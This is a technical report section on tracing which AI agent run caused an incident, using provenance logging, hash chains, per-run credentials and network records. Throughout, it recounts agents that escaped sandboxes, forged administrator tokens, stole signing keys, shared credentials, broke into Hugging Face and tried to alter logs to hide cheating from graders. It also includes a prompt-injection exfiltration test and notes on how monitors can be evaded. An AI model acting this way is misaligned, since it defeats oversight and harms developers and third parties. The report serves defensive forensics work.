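*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends W3C PROV, a general standard for recording where data came from, to agent transcripts. W3C PROV describes entities (data), activities and the agents responsible for them. The extension adds prompts, model calls, responses and tool executions. It links each model call to its prompt, its response and the model's details, and each tool execution to the model calls that informed it. Tasks can also carry scheduling data, such as the machine or processor they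 ran on. An investigator can therefore trace a result back to a prompt, or trace a bad decision forward to everything it affected. Tracing forward would help to find, for example, every run that used a stolen credential.

Souza and colleagues demonstrated the design on a workflow that imitates a metal 3D printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which a language model chooses the settings for each layer. If the choice for layer 2 looks wrong, a query retrieves the prompt and response behind it. They report no measurement of how much the system slows the work. The system depends on programmers marking each tool in the code. If a marked tool opens a shell, the record contains the tool's inputs and outputs but not necessarily what the shell's child processes did.

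Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, observe the agent from outside its code. They use eBPF, a feature of Linux that lets small, checked programs run inside the kernel. One set of probes copies the agent's messages to and from the model at the point where the software encrypts or decrypts them. Another set records system calls. AgentSight then uses three clues to connect a model's response to the actions that follow it:

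- the process that acted descends from the agent's process
- the action came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response
- a filename, address or command in the response also appears in the system call

In one test, a web page contained hidden instructions that made a coding agent send a password file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37 and connected the first web request to the theft. A second language model analyzed the merged record and flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task.

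These clues fail when an agent arranges for something to happen later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a malicious script and schedules it to run every hour. The system's scheduler starts the script, so the script doesn't descend from the agent's process, and it runs long after the time window has closed. AgentLoupe instead attaches a label to the process that sent the prompt. That process passes the label to any process it starts and any file it writes, and a program that later opens the file receives the label too. In a test of the hourly script, the label linked the scheduled connection to the conversation that had produced the script.

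In another test, one session wrote a harmful instruction into AGENTS.md, and a later session read and obeyed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. It also limits dependency explosion by giving each new, independent prompt a fresh label that cross-references the old one, so an investigator can tell the sessions apart and still see what influenced the second.

Both teams measured how much longer three coding jobs took with monitoring turned on, and Bao and colleagues also remeasured AgentSight on their own machine.

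| Job | AgentSight, first test | AgentSight, later test | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

AgentSight's average was 2.9 percent both times, and AgentLoupe's was 6.7 percent. The differences between single jobs mean little, because each figure comes from only three or five repetitions. With its label-passing turned off, AgentLoupe even appeared to speed up compiling by 0.1 percent. More importantly, Bao and colleagues have not measured how often their labels spread too far or fail to spread, so their two successful cases show only that the method can work.

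In both sets of measurements, a coding agent contacted the model and ran its commands on the same machine. DeepSeek contacts the model on one machine and runs the commands on another. A process on one machine can't descend from a process on another, and AgentLoupe keeps its labels in the memory of one kernel. A developer who separates the machines this way would need to attach the tool-call ID to each command sent to the sandbox, and have the sandbox's host record that ID with the process it starts.

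*Agent libOS* (2026) describes an environment for running agents that links the records of model calls, tools, system calls and human decisions as they happen. The links are meant to show only that one record led to another, not that the user's intention caused the action, and they cover the environment's own operations, not the whole machine. The environment also checks which records a full explanation would require and marks any that are missing. Without those marks, an investigator could mistake a gap in the records for proof that nothing happened.

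### What the common standard records

Many companies use OpenTelemetry instead of building their own tracing. It is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. Its basic unit of tracing is a span, which records one operation from start to end. The project now has conventions for what a span should contain for model calls, tool calls and agents' work.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for an agent ID, an agent version, a conversation ID and the model's name. Software must supply the agent and conversation IDs only where they apply or are available. For tool calls, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only the type of operation in every case. It recommends recording the tool's name and the tool-call ID, but leaves out tool arguments, tool results, prompts and model outputs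 unless the developer chooses to record them.

With the default settings, a developer investigating the library's complaint might learn that an agent used its shell tool at 02:14:06, and might also see the call ID, the conversation and the model. Searching the logs for the library's address wouldn't find the call, because the command that contained the address would be missing.

The conventions' agent and tool fields don't identify the container, process or network connection. A developer also has to attach OpenTelemetry's separate fields for containers, hosts and processes. The model's name may not be precise enough either. Under the conventions, a company that has customized a model should use a more specific name, but a developer that tests many checkpoints needs a unique name for each one.

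Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of spans to save money. Keeping one in ten is fine for measuring average speed, but it gives an investigator only a one-in-ten chance of finding a particular tool call. For attribution, it is better to keep the identifiers of every call and store less of the content.

The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are still changing. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by August 21, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), written for the software vendor TrueFoundry. A developer that adopts the conventions now should record which version each log uses, so that investigators can still join old and new records after a field is renamed.

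### Making later changes visible

An agent that can write to its own log can also change it. OpenAI's models sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs to hide cheating from automated graders, but none of the attempts the company observed affected the logs its graders and monitors used.

A hash chain makes such changes visible. It relies on a hash function H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing the text even slightly changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint under a good modern function such as SHA-256. The logger works as follows:

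1. It begins with an agreed starting value, h_0.
2. For the first entry, it joins h_0 to the entry's text and computes h_1 = H(h_0 || entry_1), where || means placing one after the other.
3. For each later entry, it uses the previous fingerprint in the same way, so h_i = H(h_{i-1} || entry_i).
4. At regular intervals, it sends the latest fingerprint to a separate system that never lets anyone change an old value.
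5. To check the log, an investigator repeats the calculation from h_0 and compares the result with the saved fingerprint.

Suppose entry 1 is "run 8812 starts", entry 2 is "tool call 37 contacts the library" and entry 3 is "run 8812 ends". If somebody later changes entry 2 to "tool call 37 lists files", h_2 changes. Because h_3 depends on h_2, h_3 changes too and no longer matches the saved value.

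The fourth step is essential because anyone who controls the whole log file can change entry 2 and then recalculate h_2 and h_3, which leaves a chain with no internal errors. They can also delete the last entries, because the shorter chain is still valid. Only the copy of h_3 stored elsewhere reveals either change. If the logger sends a fingerprint once a minute, an intruder can still rewrite up to a minute of recent entries undetected.

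A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the logger wrote it. If a faulty harness records tool call 37 under run 8811 instead of 8812, the logger computes the false entry's fingerprint as usual, and every later check succeeds. The checks also succeed if an agent has taken over the harness and falsifies the entry, or if the harness never records the call. The best protection is a second record from a system that doesn't depend on the first. If the gateway's log shows that the connection came from run 8812's container, an investigator can see that the harness's entry is wrong.

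The logger also has to run somewhere the agent can't control. A log inside the sandbox is unsafe, and one on the host machine may not be much better. On July 9, two of OpenAI's agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. Ten days later, agents read the credentials of the monitoring tool's sensors. Zheng and colleagues describe their probes as watching "tamper-proof boundaries", but someone with full control of a Linux machine can normally remove such probes. BackTracker's logger ran beneath the operating system it was watching, in the software that ran that system as a virtual machine. Even then, an intruder who took over the watched system's kernel could act untracked.

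A developer should therefore send each log entry off the machine as soon as possible, through a service that can add entries but not read or delete them. Staff should treat a sensor that stops sending data as a possible attack. Since the incident, OpenAI has been adding sensors to its host machines and setting a common minimum level of monitoring for accounts, networks and control systems across its research environments.

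### What the logging costs

Storing the identifiers is probably affordable. In its busiest test, BackTracker produced 1.2 GB of log data a day from one computer and slowed the work by 9 percent. For agents, a rough estimate can start from Bao and colleagues' hourly-script test, in which five exchanges with the model produced 165 entries, or 33 per exchange. At that rate, a run with 100 exchanges would need about 1.7 MB if each entry takes up 500 bytes. Three million such runs a day, roughly the number of sandboxes that one DeepSeek unit handles, would need about 5 TB before compression.

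Content can take far more space if the developer saves the model's full input at every step, because an agent usually resends the whole conversation each time. If each of 100 steps adds 2 KB, the finished conversation is 200 KB, but the saved inputs total about 10 MB, or 50 times as much. The developer can avoid this repetition by storing each message once and putting a reference to it in the log. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping content in separate storage, partly because the developer can then give fewer people access to it.

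Privacy is a harder problem because engineers use coding agents for much of their day, and a full record of their prompts could reveal unfinished work, complaints about colleagues or personal matters mentioned in passing. If an agent handles customers' files, the log will contain parts of those too. Storing transcripts separately from identifiers helps because investigators can use the identifiers to find the run before anybody opens a transcript, and then read one person's session instead of thousands. The developer should still tell its staff what it records, how long it keeps the records and who may read them.

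Logs also end up containing secrets, because agents put passwords and access tokens into commands, and tools return files that contain more of them. A tool like AgentSight increases this risk because it copies messages before they are encrypted. A central store of such logs would be an attractive target for an intruder, which could be one of the developer's own agents.

Deleting every secret from the logs would make attribution harder, because OpenAI and Hugging Face made their connection partly by comparing credentials. The logger can instead replace each token with its hash, so that two companies using the same hash function can check whether they hold the same token without revealing it. This is safe for long random tokens but not for ordinary passwords, because an attacker can hash millions of likely passwords and look for a match. The developer can protect passwords by mixing a secret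 key into the hash, but another company then needs the key to compare hashes.

Hash chains also make it awkward to delete personal data, because removing an old entry breaks the chain. The developer can avoid this by putting only the identifiers and a hash of the content into the chain. Each hash should include a random value, so that nobody can recover a short text by hashing likely guesses. The developer stores the content and the random value elsewhere and can delete both when the retention period ends. After that, an investigator can still tie the connection to run 8812 but can no longer read what the agent wrote.

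## Can an agent's credentials show which agent acted?

A log entry can identify a run only if something distinguishes that run's requests from all the others. When a program connects to another system, it usually presents a credential, such as a password, a key or a token (a piece of data that grants access), and the system logs the name that goes with it. If every run had its own credential, one line in the package server's log could identify the run without a long chain of joins through gateways and containers.

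### What a shared credential hides

OpenAI reports that its agents built their first message board using only their shared login for the package server. The table shows how a hypothetical exchange on such a board would look in the server's log.

| Time | With one shared login | With a login for each run |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:04 | research-jobs uploads note A | run 8812 uploads note A |
| 02:10:09 | research-jobs reads note A | run 8790 reads note A |
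| 02:11:30 | research-jobs uploads note B | run 8790 uploads note B |

The right-hand column shows two runs exchanging messages, but the middle column could show a single program saving notes for itself. An investigator who sees only the shared login may therefore not realize that the runs communicated, let alone know which run wrote what.

Sharing a login also makes it harder to intervene. Revoking the login interrupts every job that uses it, so staff who are still unsure whether an agent caused the incident have a reason to leave it active. Unusual behavior is harder to spot too, because one run's odd requests are mixed in with the ordinary requests of hundreds of others.

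The June break-in at the package server started from the same shared login. An agent used it to obtain a genuine refresh token, which a program exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. The agent submitted the refresh token with a forged access token that claimed administrator rights but had an invalid signature. Because of a software flaw, the server issued a valid administrator token, which the agents used to create their two administrator accounts. Anyone tracing those accounts through the credentials alone could identify the shared login but not the agent that had used it.

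The accounts were called karchive7dee-admin and minizfe78. KArchive and miniz are open-source software libraries, so the agents may have named the accounts after the libraries they were assigned to attack. If so, the names could, by luck, have narrowed the search to a few runs.

*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people commonly share their own passwords with agents, which leaves nobody clearly accountable for what the agents do. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it.

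### A separate credential for each run

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an established standard for issuing identities to running software. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists it as one option for agents. A SPIFFE credential can be a certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a given name. The program holds the matching private key and uses it to make signatures that others can check with the public key but can't produce themselves.

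For run 8812 in the library example, a developer could set it up as follows:

1. The scheduler starts the run in container 417 and registers it with an identity service.
2. The server that hosts the container proves to the identity service which machine it is, for example with a signed statement from the cloud provider.
3. The run's program asks a small helper on the same server for a credential. It doesn't need a password to ask.
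4. The helper checks with the operating system which process is asking and which container it belongs to.
5. If the answer matches the registration, the program receives a certificate for the name `spiffe://dev.example/run/8812`, valid for an hour.
6. The program presents the certificate to the package server and proves that it holds the private key. The server logs the name.

The third and fourth steps remove the need for a starting password, which developers might otherwise copy into every container. The credential's short lifetime limits how long a thief can use it and how far back an investigator has to look. NIST notes that companies often run short-lived agents without giving them equally short-lived credentials. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) also proposes a short-lived, unique identity for each agent.

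SPIFFE lets a company choose how specific its names are. The company can give every copy of a program the same name, which is often enough for a web service. A developer that names all its runs `spiffe://dev.example/evaluation` has better security than with a shared password, but its investigators still can't tell the runs apart by name. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that standards engineers have often been imprecise about the difference between a piece of software and one instance of it.

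Issuing a name to every run is feasible even at DeepSeek's scale. Three million sandboxes a day would require an average of about 35 new identities a second. With 380,000 sandboxes active at once and a renewal every half hour, the service would also handle about 210 renewals a second. Computers can produce signatures much faster than that. Keeping the registrations correct is probably harder, because when the scheduler reuses a sandbox for another run, the old name must be removed before the new run starts.

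### Naming the person as well as the agent

A run's certificate doesn't show whose authority the run is using. If an engineer asks a coding agent to fetch a package that only certain staff can download, the server has to identify both the engineer and the agent. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account, has an extension for this called token exchange. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published it in 2020 as RFC 8693.

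The extension separates impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the agent receives a token that names only the engineer, so the server can't tell them apart. With delegation, the token names both. To get one, the agent's harness sends a token service proof of the engineer's login and proof of the run's identity. The service checks both, decides whether this engineer may delegate this task to this run, and returns a new signed token. Its contents might look like this:

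```
{
  "iss": "login.dev.example",
  "sub": "maria.ortiz",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://dev.example/run/8812" },
  "aud": "packages.dev.example",
  "scope": "packages:read",
  "iat": 1788228600,
  "exp": 1788229500,
  "jti": "tok-50417",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint-of-run-key" }
}
```

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The developer's login service issued the token |
| `sub` (subject) | The authority belongs to Maria Ortiz, an engineer |
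| `act` (actor) | Run 8812 is using that authority on her behalf |
| `aud` (audience) | Only the package server should accept the token |
| `scope` | The run may download packages but not upload anything |
| `iat` (issued at) | The service issued it at 02:10:00 UTC on September 1, 2026, written as seconds since the start of 1970 |
| `exp` (expires) | It stops working 15 minutes later, at 02:25:00 |
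| `jti` (token ID) | This number lets an investigator match the package server's log to the login service's |
| `cnf` (confirmation) | The sender must prove that it holds the key with this fingerprint |

If run 8812 starts a second agent to do part of the work, the new token's `act` line names the second agent and contains another `act` line for run 8812. An investigator can read the whole chain from one token. Under RFC 8693, a server decides whether to allow a request based on the subject and the current actor. The earlier actors are listed for information only.

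The extra line is useful only if the package server logs it. If the server records only the `sub` value, its log will look as if Maria Ortiz downloaded the package herself. Even a complete token shows only what she allowed the run to do, which may be broader than what she asked for. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions want records to distinguish clearly between what a person intended and what an agent carried out. To make that distinction, investigators need the instruction itself.

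Automated jobs start many runs with no engineer present. The subject field should then name the job, and a separate record should show who set it up. Naming an engineer just to fill the field would create false evidence against that engineer.

### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had caused an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in December 2025. According to the newspaper, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. The interruption reportedly lasted 13 hours (Engadget, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*). GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* notes that the newspaper attributed at least two outages to AI coding tools.

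Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* cites AWS employees who said that the company treats an AI tool as part of the person using it, so the tool gets the same permissions. In the outages, neither the engineers nor their agents needed a second person's approval.

In a rebuttal published on February 20, Amazon said the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries. It nevertheless introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

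Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But Tom's Hardware quotes Amazon as saying that the cause was user error "in both instances". Both statements could be true if the second incident affected a system outside AWS, though some doubt remains about what happened.

Amazon and the newspaper disagree mostly about what to blame for the December event. Amazon doesn't claim in its rebuttal that a person made the damaging change by hand. A narrower role (the set of permissions the engineer was using) would have blocked the change, and the overly broad role might have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a different change. It is therefore reasonable for Amazon to call the role the fault it needed to fix and for the newspaper to report that an AI tool took the action.

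A separate identity for Kiro would have made it easier to tell whether the agent or the engineer acted. When an agent works under an engineer's role, the cloud service's records show the role, and an investigator has to use the tool's own records to find out which of them issued each command. Amazon hasn't explained how it did this. With its own identity, Kiro would have appeared in the log by name, and Amazon could have denied it permission to delete an environment without taking that permission from the engineer. The argument over who was at fault would have continued, because a log can't show whether it was sensible to give the tool such access.

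Asking the engineer to approve each step may not give a clearer record of responsibility. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" by reflex. An approval in the log is then weak evidence that whoever clicked understood the action.

### Showing an identity to outsiders

A certificate from a developer's internal identity service is of little use to the university library, which has no reason to trust that service and may never see the certificate. Outsiders need a way to check an agent's identity for themselves. Web Bot Auth, a proposal under development at the IETF, applies an existing standard called HTTP Message Signatures to automated visitors to websites:

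1. The developer publishes a public key at a standard location on its own website.
2. The agent's software signs selected parts of each web request, such as the name of the site and the time, with the matching private key.
3. The request includes the signature, the key's fingerprint and the place where the site can find the public key.
4. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature.

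Anyone can write a developer's name into an unsigned request, but only someone able to use the developer's private key can produce a valid signature. OpenAI has signed its ChatGPT agent's web requests this way since 2025. But a developer may use the same key for every copy of a product, so the signature identifies the company and perhaps the product, but not the run. The signature may also cover only the site's name and the time, in which case it doesn't prove what else the request contained.

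A developer could trace a request to a specific run without publishing its run numbers. Each signature can include a nonce, a random value used only once, and the signing service can record which run each nonce belonged to. If the library reported a suspicious request with its signature, the developer could look up the nonce and find run 8812. This would work only if the library had kept the signature, and many websites' ordinary access logs don't include signatures.

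Alan Chan and colleagues proposed more specific public identifiers in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, would have an ID that the parties dealing with it could use to look up related information. One reason they give is that, after an incident, it may be unclear whom to investigate or whom to ask to shut the system down. They compare the idea to identifying a particular aircraft, which also tells an investigator about other aircraft of the same type.

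South and co-authors focus on showing who authorized the agent. Their design extends OAuth and a related login standard with three linked tokens: one for the user, one for the agent and one recording what the user has delegated to the agent. A service can then check the agent's authority before acting on a request and keep the tokens as evidence. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a later white paper with South as lead editor, says delegation among highly autonomous agents still needs work.

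More specific identifiers also reveal more about people. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If services could link all of that agent's requests, they could learn things that no single service needed to know. Using a new nonce for each request avoids most of this because only the developer can link the nonces, though the user still has to trust the developer with the record that links them.

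### Where standards and products stand

A developer can already use SPIFFE and token exchange inside its own network. Standards for agents that cross company boundaries are less advanced. At the IETF's meeting in San Francisco in November 2026, the OAuth group held a joint session with WIMSE, a group working on identities for software that runs across several systems. Flanagan also describes AUDIT, a "Birds of a Feather" session on tracing how agents delegate work and interact. The IETF uses these sessions to discuss a topic before deciding whether to form a working group.

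NIST is at an early stage too. In a February 2026 paper, Booth and colleagues asked how an organization could tie an agent's actions to a person's authorization in a way that nobody could later deny. According to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the paper drew over 600 formal responses, but in November NIST was still only planning its demonstration project. The initial project would cover agents inside a company but not those from untrusted outside sources, so it wouldn't help the library. NIST has meanwhile published two blog posts on the subject, most recently *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

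The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners advise organizations to treat every agent as a distinct identity with narrow permissions, according to Enterprise Security Tech. In September, Nvidia announced an Open Agent Safety Platform. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes the platform as combining software controls on an agent's identity and access with optional hardware monitoring. The announcement shows that developers can buy such controls, but not how many have given each run its own identity.

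### A credential identifies a key, not its user

Suppose every run has its own credential, and the package server's log shows a request made with run 8812's credential. Whoever sent the request was able to use that credential, but the sender may not have been run 8812.

Agents may pass credentials to each other. In July, OpenAI's agents posted working credentials on their message board, and other runs used them. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent used a credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. If agents had shared their own run credentials in the same way, anything other runs did with them would have appeared in the logs under the run that posted the credential.

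People outside the company can steal credentials as well. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly warned about OpenClaw users who had left the agent's control page open to the internet. A visitor could read every credential the agent used, including its signing keys, then pose as the agent's owner and copy data through the agent's existing connections, and the traffic would look normal.

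A stolen signing key is worse, because its holder can create new credentials. On July 13, agents ran their own code inside OpenAI's package server, stole the key it used to sign tokens, and used it to create an administrator token. The server accepted the token because the signature was genuine. Someone with such a key can usually write any name into a token, including the name of a run that wasn't involved. The key also remains useful after the run that stole it ends. Agents in a later run reused the stolen key on July 19, after finding it and the code for forging tokens in a part of the server that anyone could read.

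Records from the token service can expose some forgeries. If the service logs the ID of every token it issues, a token whose ID isn't in the log must be forged. A forger could copy the ID of a real token, but the forged token's other fields would then also have to match the log. This check requires a log that the forger can't edit, and the service should keep its signing key on a different system from the one that accepts the tokens. OpenAI's package server both held the signing key and accepted the tokens, so agents who broke into it could sign tokens that it would accept.

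A credential may also be anonymous. On July 9, after OpenAI had removed the shared login, agents got the package server to issue them anonymous access tokens valid for a year. Later attempts to use these tokens to gain administrator rights failed. But any request an agent made with such a token would have been even harder to trace than one made with the shared login, which at least belonged to a known group of jobs.

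Intruders can also use other software's credentials. During the July 19 activity in OpenAI's cloud, agents used tokens belonging to a controller, a program that manages other programs, to start a new container with access to its host machine. The tokens correctly identified the controller but did not show that agents were using them. SPIFFE has the same weakness, because its checks establish which workload is requesting a credential, not whether an agent has taken over that workload.

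An agent that has left its intended path may not use its developer's credentials. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents used strangers' leaked logins and an application that required no login, so the records at those services would have shown the account owners or no one. This would have been true even if OpenAI had a perfect system of run identities.

### Binding a key to a machine or a connection

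An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it. The `cnf` line in the sample token prevents this by tying the token to a private key. Under a standard called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the run creates a key pair, and the token service puts the public key's fingerprint into the token. For each request, the run uses the private key to sign a short statement giving the address, the method (such as reading or sending data) and the time. The server checks that the signing key matches the fingerprint. If an agent copies the token to a message board without the private key, another run can't use it.

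Another method binds the token to an encrypted connection. When the run opens the connection, it proves that it holds its certificate's private key, and the server accepts the token only over a connection opened with that certificate. This fits well with SPIFFE, which already supplies the certificate. But if a gateway ends the run's connection and opens its own to the server, the server receives the gateway's certificate instead, and the developer has to pass on the run's identity another way.

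Both methods fail if the agent can copy the private key along with the token. A security chip can prevent this by keeping the key inside and producing signatures on request. Such a signature shows that the request reached that chip, which rules out a thief who only copied files. However, a program that controls the machine can still request a signature and send it to someone elsewhere. One chip may also serve all 600 sandboxes on a server. Its signature then identifies only the server, and identifying the run requires a trustworthy record of which sandbox requested the signature.

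Keeping the credential out of the sandbox may be simpler. A program outside the sandbox can recognize each sandbox by its private network link, add the right credential to approved requests and log the run's ID. The agent never receives the credential, so it can't post or lose it. The program has to run outside the virtual machine that contains the sandbox, because OpenAI's agents took over such machines.

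None of these methods can bind a password that a stranger leaked on the internet to an agent. If run 8812 used such a password to log in to the library, the developer's token service would have no record of it, and the investigators would have to look for the connection in the traffic leaving the sandbox.

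## What can outbound traffic reveal, and what does it miss?

Even if run 8812 got into the library with a stranger's leaked password, its requests had to leave the developer's network, and the equipment along the way may have recorded them. These records don't depend on which credential the agent used or on whether the harness logged its tool call, and an agent that controls only its own sandbox can't edit them. Their main weakness is that most internet traffic is encrypted, so the equipment between the two ends can't read its content.

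### What each kind of record contains

A firewall allows or refuses connections according to a set of rules, and it can log each decision. Routers and cloud networks can also produce flow records. A flow record lists the address and port at each end of a connection, the start and end times, and the number of bytes sent each way, but it doesn't include the content of the traffic.

Neither record necessarily includes a website's name, and one address at a hosting company may serve thousands of sites. Investigators can often get the name from the lookup a program makes before it connects. The program requests the site's address from a name server, which can log the request and the machine that sent it. The program usually also sends the site's name unencrypted at the start of the connection. Newer methods can encrypt both the lookup and this name, so a developer that wants lookup records should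 make its sandboxes use its own name server.

A proxy makes web requests on a sandbox's behalf. A simple proxy passes encrypted data along and can log only the site's name and the amount of data. An inspecting proxy decrypts the sandbox's request, reads it and sends it to the site over a second encrypted connection. This works only if the sandbox trusts the proxy's certificate, which the developer can arrange when it builds the sandbox.

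When a program starts an encrypted connection, it sends a list of the encryption methods and options it supports. A monitoring tool can condense that list into a short code called a connection fingerprint. A Python script and a web browser usually have different fingerprints, even if the script sends a browser's name with its requests. But 600 sandboxes built from the same image will have the same fingerprints, so a fingerprint can identify the software but not which run made the connection.

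For the library case, the records might contain the following:

| Record | What investigators would learn | What they still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall log | An internal address connected to the library's address at 02:14:07 | How much data it copied |
| Flow record | The connection lasted 17 minutes and brought in 60 MB | Which pages or files those were |
| Name lookup | A machine asked for the library's address at 02:14:06 | Whether it then connected |
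| Simple proxy | The site's name and the amount of data | Which login the agent used |
| Inspecting proxy | The full requests, including the leaked password | Why the agent sent them |
| Connection fingerprint | A Python program opened the connection | Which of the Python programs it was |

OpenAI had a proxy called WebCache, which gave some research jobs access to the web under central controls. Agents used it on May 26 when they created a repository and a relay program on Hugging Face. OpenAI can date their steps to the minute. They wrote a file to a repository at 20:04, which OpenAI describes as a write "logged via WebCache", then asked to create a private dataset at 20:15 and installed the relay at 20:49. Flow records for the same hour would have contained only encrypted connections to Hugging Face, which AI researchers use all day.

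The timing and volume of traffic can still be revealing when its content is hidden. After the agents broke into Hugging Face's production workers, they installed a script that fetched new commands every five seconds. Such a regular pattern stands out in flow records, though an attacker can easily vary the interval. A list of suspicious addresses wouldn't have helped, because the script fetched its commands from a public dataset on Hugging Face itself.

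Traffic volume can help find a large theft, such as the 731 MB file that agents copied into OpenAI's environment on July 12. It's less useful when an agent repackages what it takes. In another case that day, agents encrypted a 16 MB archive and uploaded it in five parts, so no single upload matched the size of the original.

### Many machines behind one address

A sandbox normally has a private address that works only inside the developer's network. When the sandbox contacts an outside site, a gateway replaces the private address with a public one that many machines share. The gateway also assigns a port number to the connection so it can send replies to the right machine. This is called network address translation, and it can happen more than once. In the library case, the server translated the container's address, and then the gateway translated the server's.

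| Point on the route | Source address | Source port |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving container 417 | 172.17.0.9 | 50112 |
| Leaving the server | 10.0.4.17 | 36650 |
| Arriving at the library | 203.0.113.8 | 41822 |

A gateway or server needs its row of the translation table only while the connection is open, so unless it logs the row, nobody can reconstruct the translation later. The log should also include the destination, because some gateways use the same public port for two simultaneous connections to different sites.

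The victim also has to keep its own record of the traffic. *Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers* (RFC 6302; Durand, Gashinsky and colleagues, 2011) recommends that servers log the visitor's address, the source port and a time accurate to the second. Durand and colleagues wrote it a few months after the central pool of older-style internet addresses ran out, when they expected internet providers to put more and more customers behind each remaining address. They prefer times in UTC because a time zone can get lost as a report passes from one organization to another.

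Many server operators don't follow this advice. According to *Approaches to Address the Availability of Information in Criminal Investigations*, a later proposal to the IETF, internet-facing servers don't routinely log source ports, which makes it harder for police to identify suspects. An AI developer may have the same difficulty when a victim reports only an address and a time.

The developer then has to match the two sides by time. Suppose it has 10,000 containers, and each contacts a popular code-hosting site once every 100 seconds. The site reports one abusive connection but not its source port. The number of candidates is the rate of connections multiplied by the length of the period in which the abusive one could have started:

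1. The containers make 10,000 / 100 = 100 connections to the site each second.
2. The two organizations' clocks may disagree by up to 2 seconds in either direction, so the period is 4 seconds long.
3. That leaves 100 × 4 = 400 candidates.

Now suppose the report comes from an obscure site that all the containers together contact three times an hour. The expected number of unrelated connections in the same 4 seconds is 3 / 3,600 × 4, or about 0.003. An unrelated connection would appear in only about one such period in 300, so any connection the developer finds there is very probably the one the site reported.

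The second calculation assumes that each container's destinations are independent of the others'. But agents working on the same test may all find the same obscure site within minutes, particularly if they share tips on a message board. An average taken over a quiet week would then make a match look far more conclusive than it is.

With the source port, a connection to a popular site is no harder to trace than one to an obscure site, because 400 connections in 4 seconds normally have 400 different ports. The time still matters because gateways reuse ports. One that assigns 64,000 ports in order, at 100 connections a second, returns to the same port after about 11 minutes. With this gateway, a 2-second error doesn't matter, but an investigator who misreads the time zone by an hour may identify the wrong container. Durand and colleagues also warn that some gateways reuse a port almost immediately.

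Long connections also make matching harder, because a website's log often gives the time of a request, and one connection can carry many requests. If each connection to the popular site stays open for 30 seconds, the abusive request could belong to any connection that started during the 4-second period or up to 30 seconds before it. Without the port, that raises the number of candidates from 400 to 3,400. Gateways should therefore log when each connection ended as well as when it began.

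### Blocking by default

Under default blocking, a firewall refuses every outbound connection except those to a short list of approved destinations. Default blocking is mainly meant for containment, but it also makes attribution easier by removing most of the innocent traffic. If the 10,000 containers are not allowed to contact the code-hosting site, investigators no longer have to distinguish the abusive connection from 400 ordinary ones. Any connection to that site came through either an approved service or a gap in the rules, so investigators have far fewer routes to check.

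The firewall also records failed attempts. A firewall inside the network can log a refused connection with the sending machine's private address, before any translation, so the entry identifies the machine. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls refused a connection from an agent that had just taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox. The agent then got out through the package server. Three days earlier, someone or something had tried and failed three times to reach outside addresses through the newly rebuilt package server, about 35 hours before an attempt succeeded. Software also causes many harmless refusals, for example when it checks for updates, so staff would need to sort refusals by destination and by what the job was supposed to do.

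Shared services, such as a server that distributes software packages, need their own restrictions. Haldar argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* that the sandboxes lacked ordinary monitoring of inbound and outbound traffic, and that this was a more basic failure than anything in the models' motives. The first outside site that agents reached after the rebuild was the public bug tracker for Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome browser. This supports Haldar's view, because a package server has little reason to connect to a bug tracker. An alert about that connection at 00:06 on July 8 would have come more than three days before agents obtained secrets from Hugging Face's production systems. Traffic to Hugging Face would have been harder to judge, since a server that supplies AI researchers might well need files from there.

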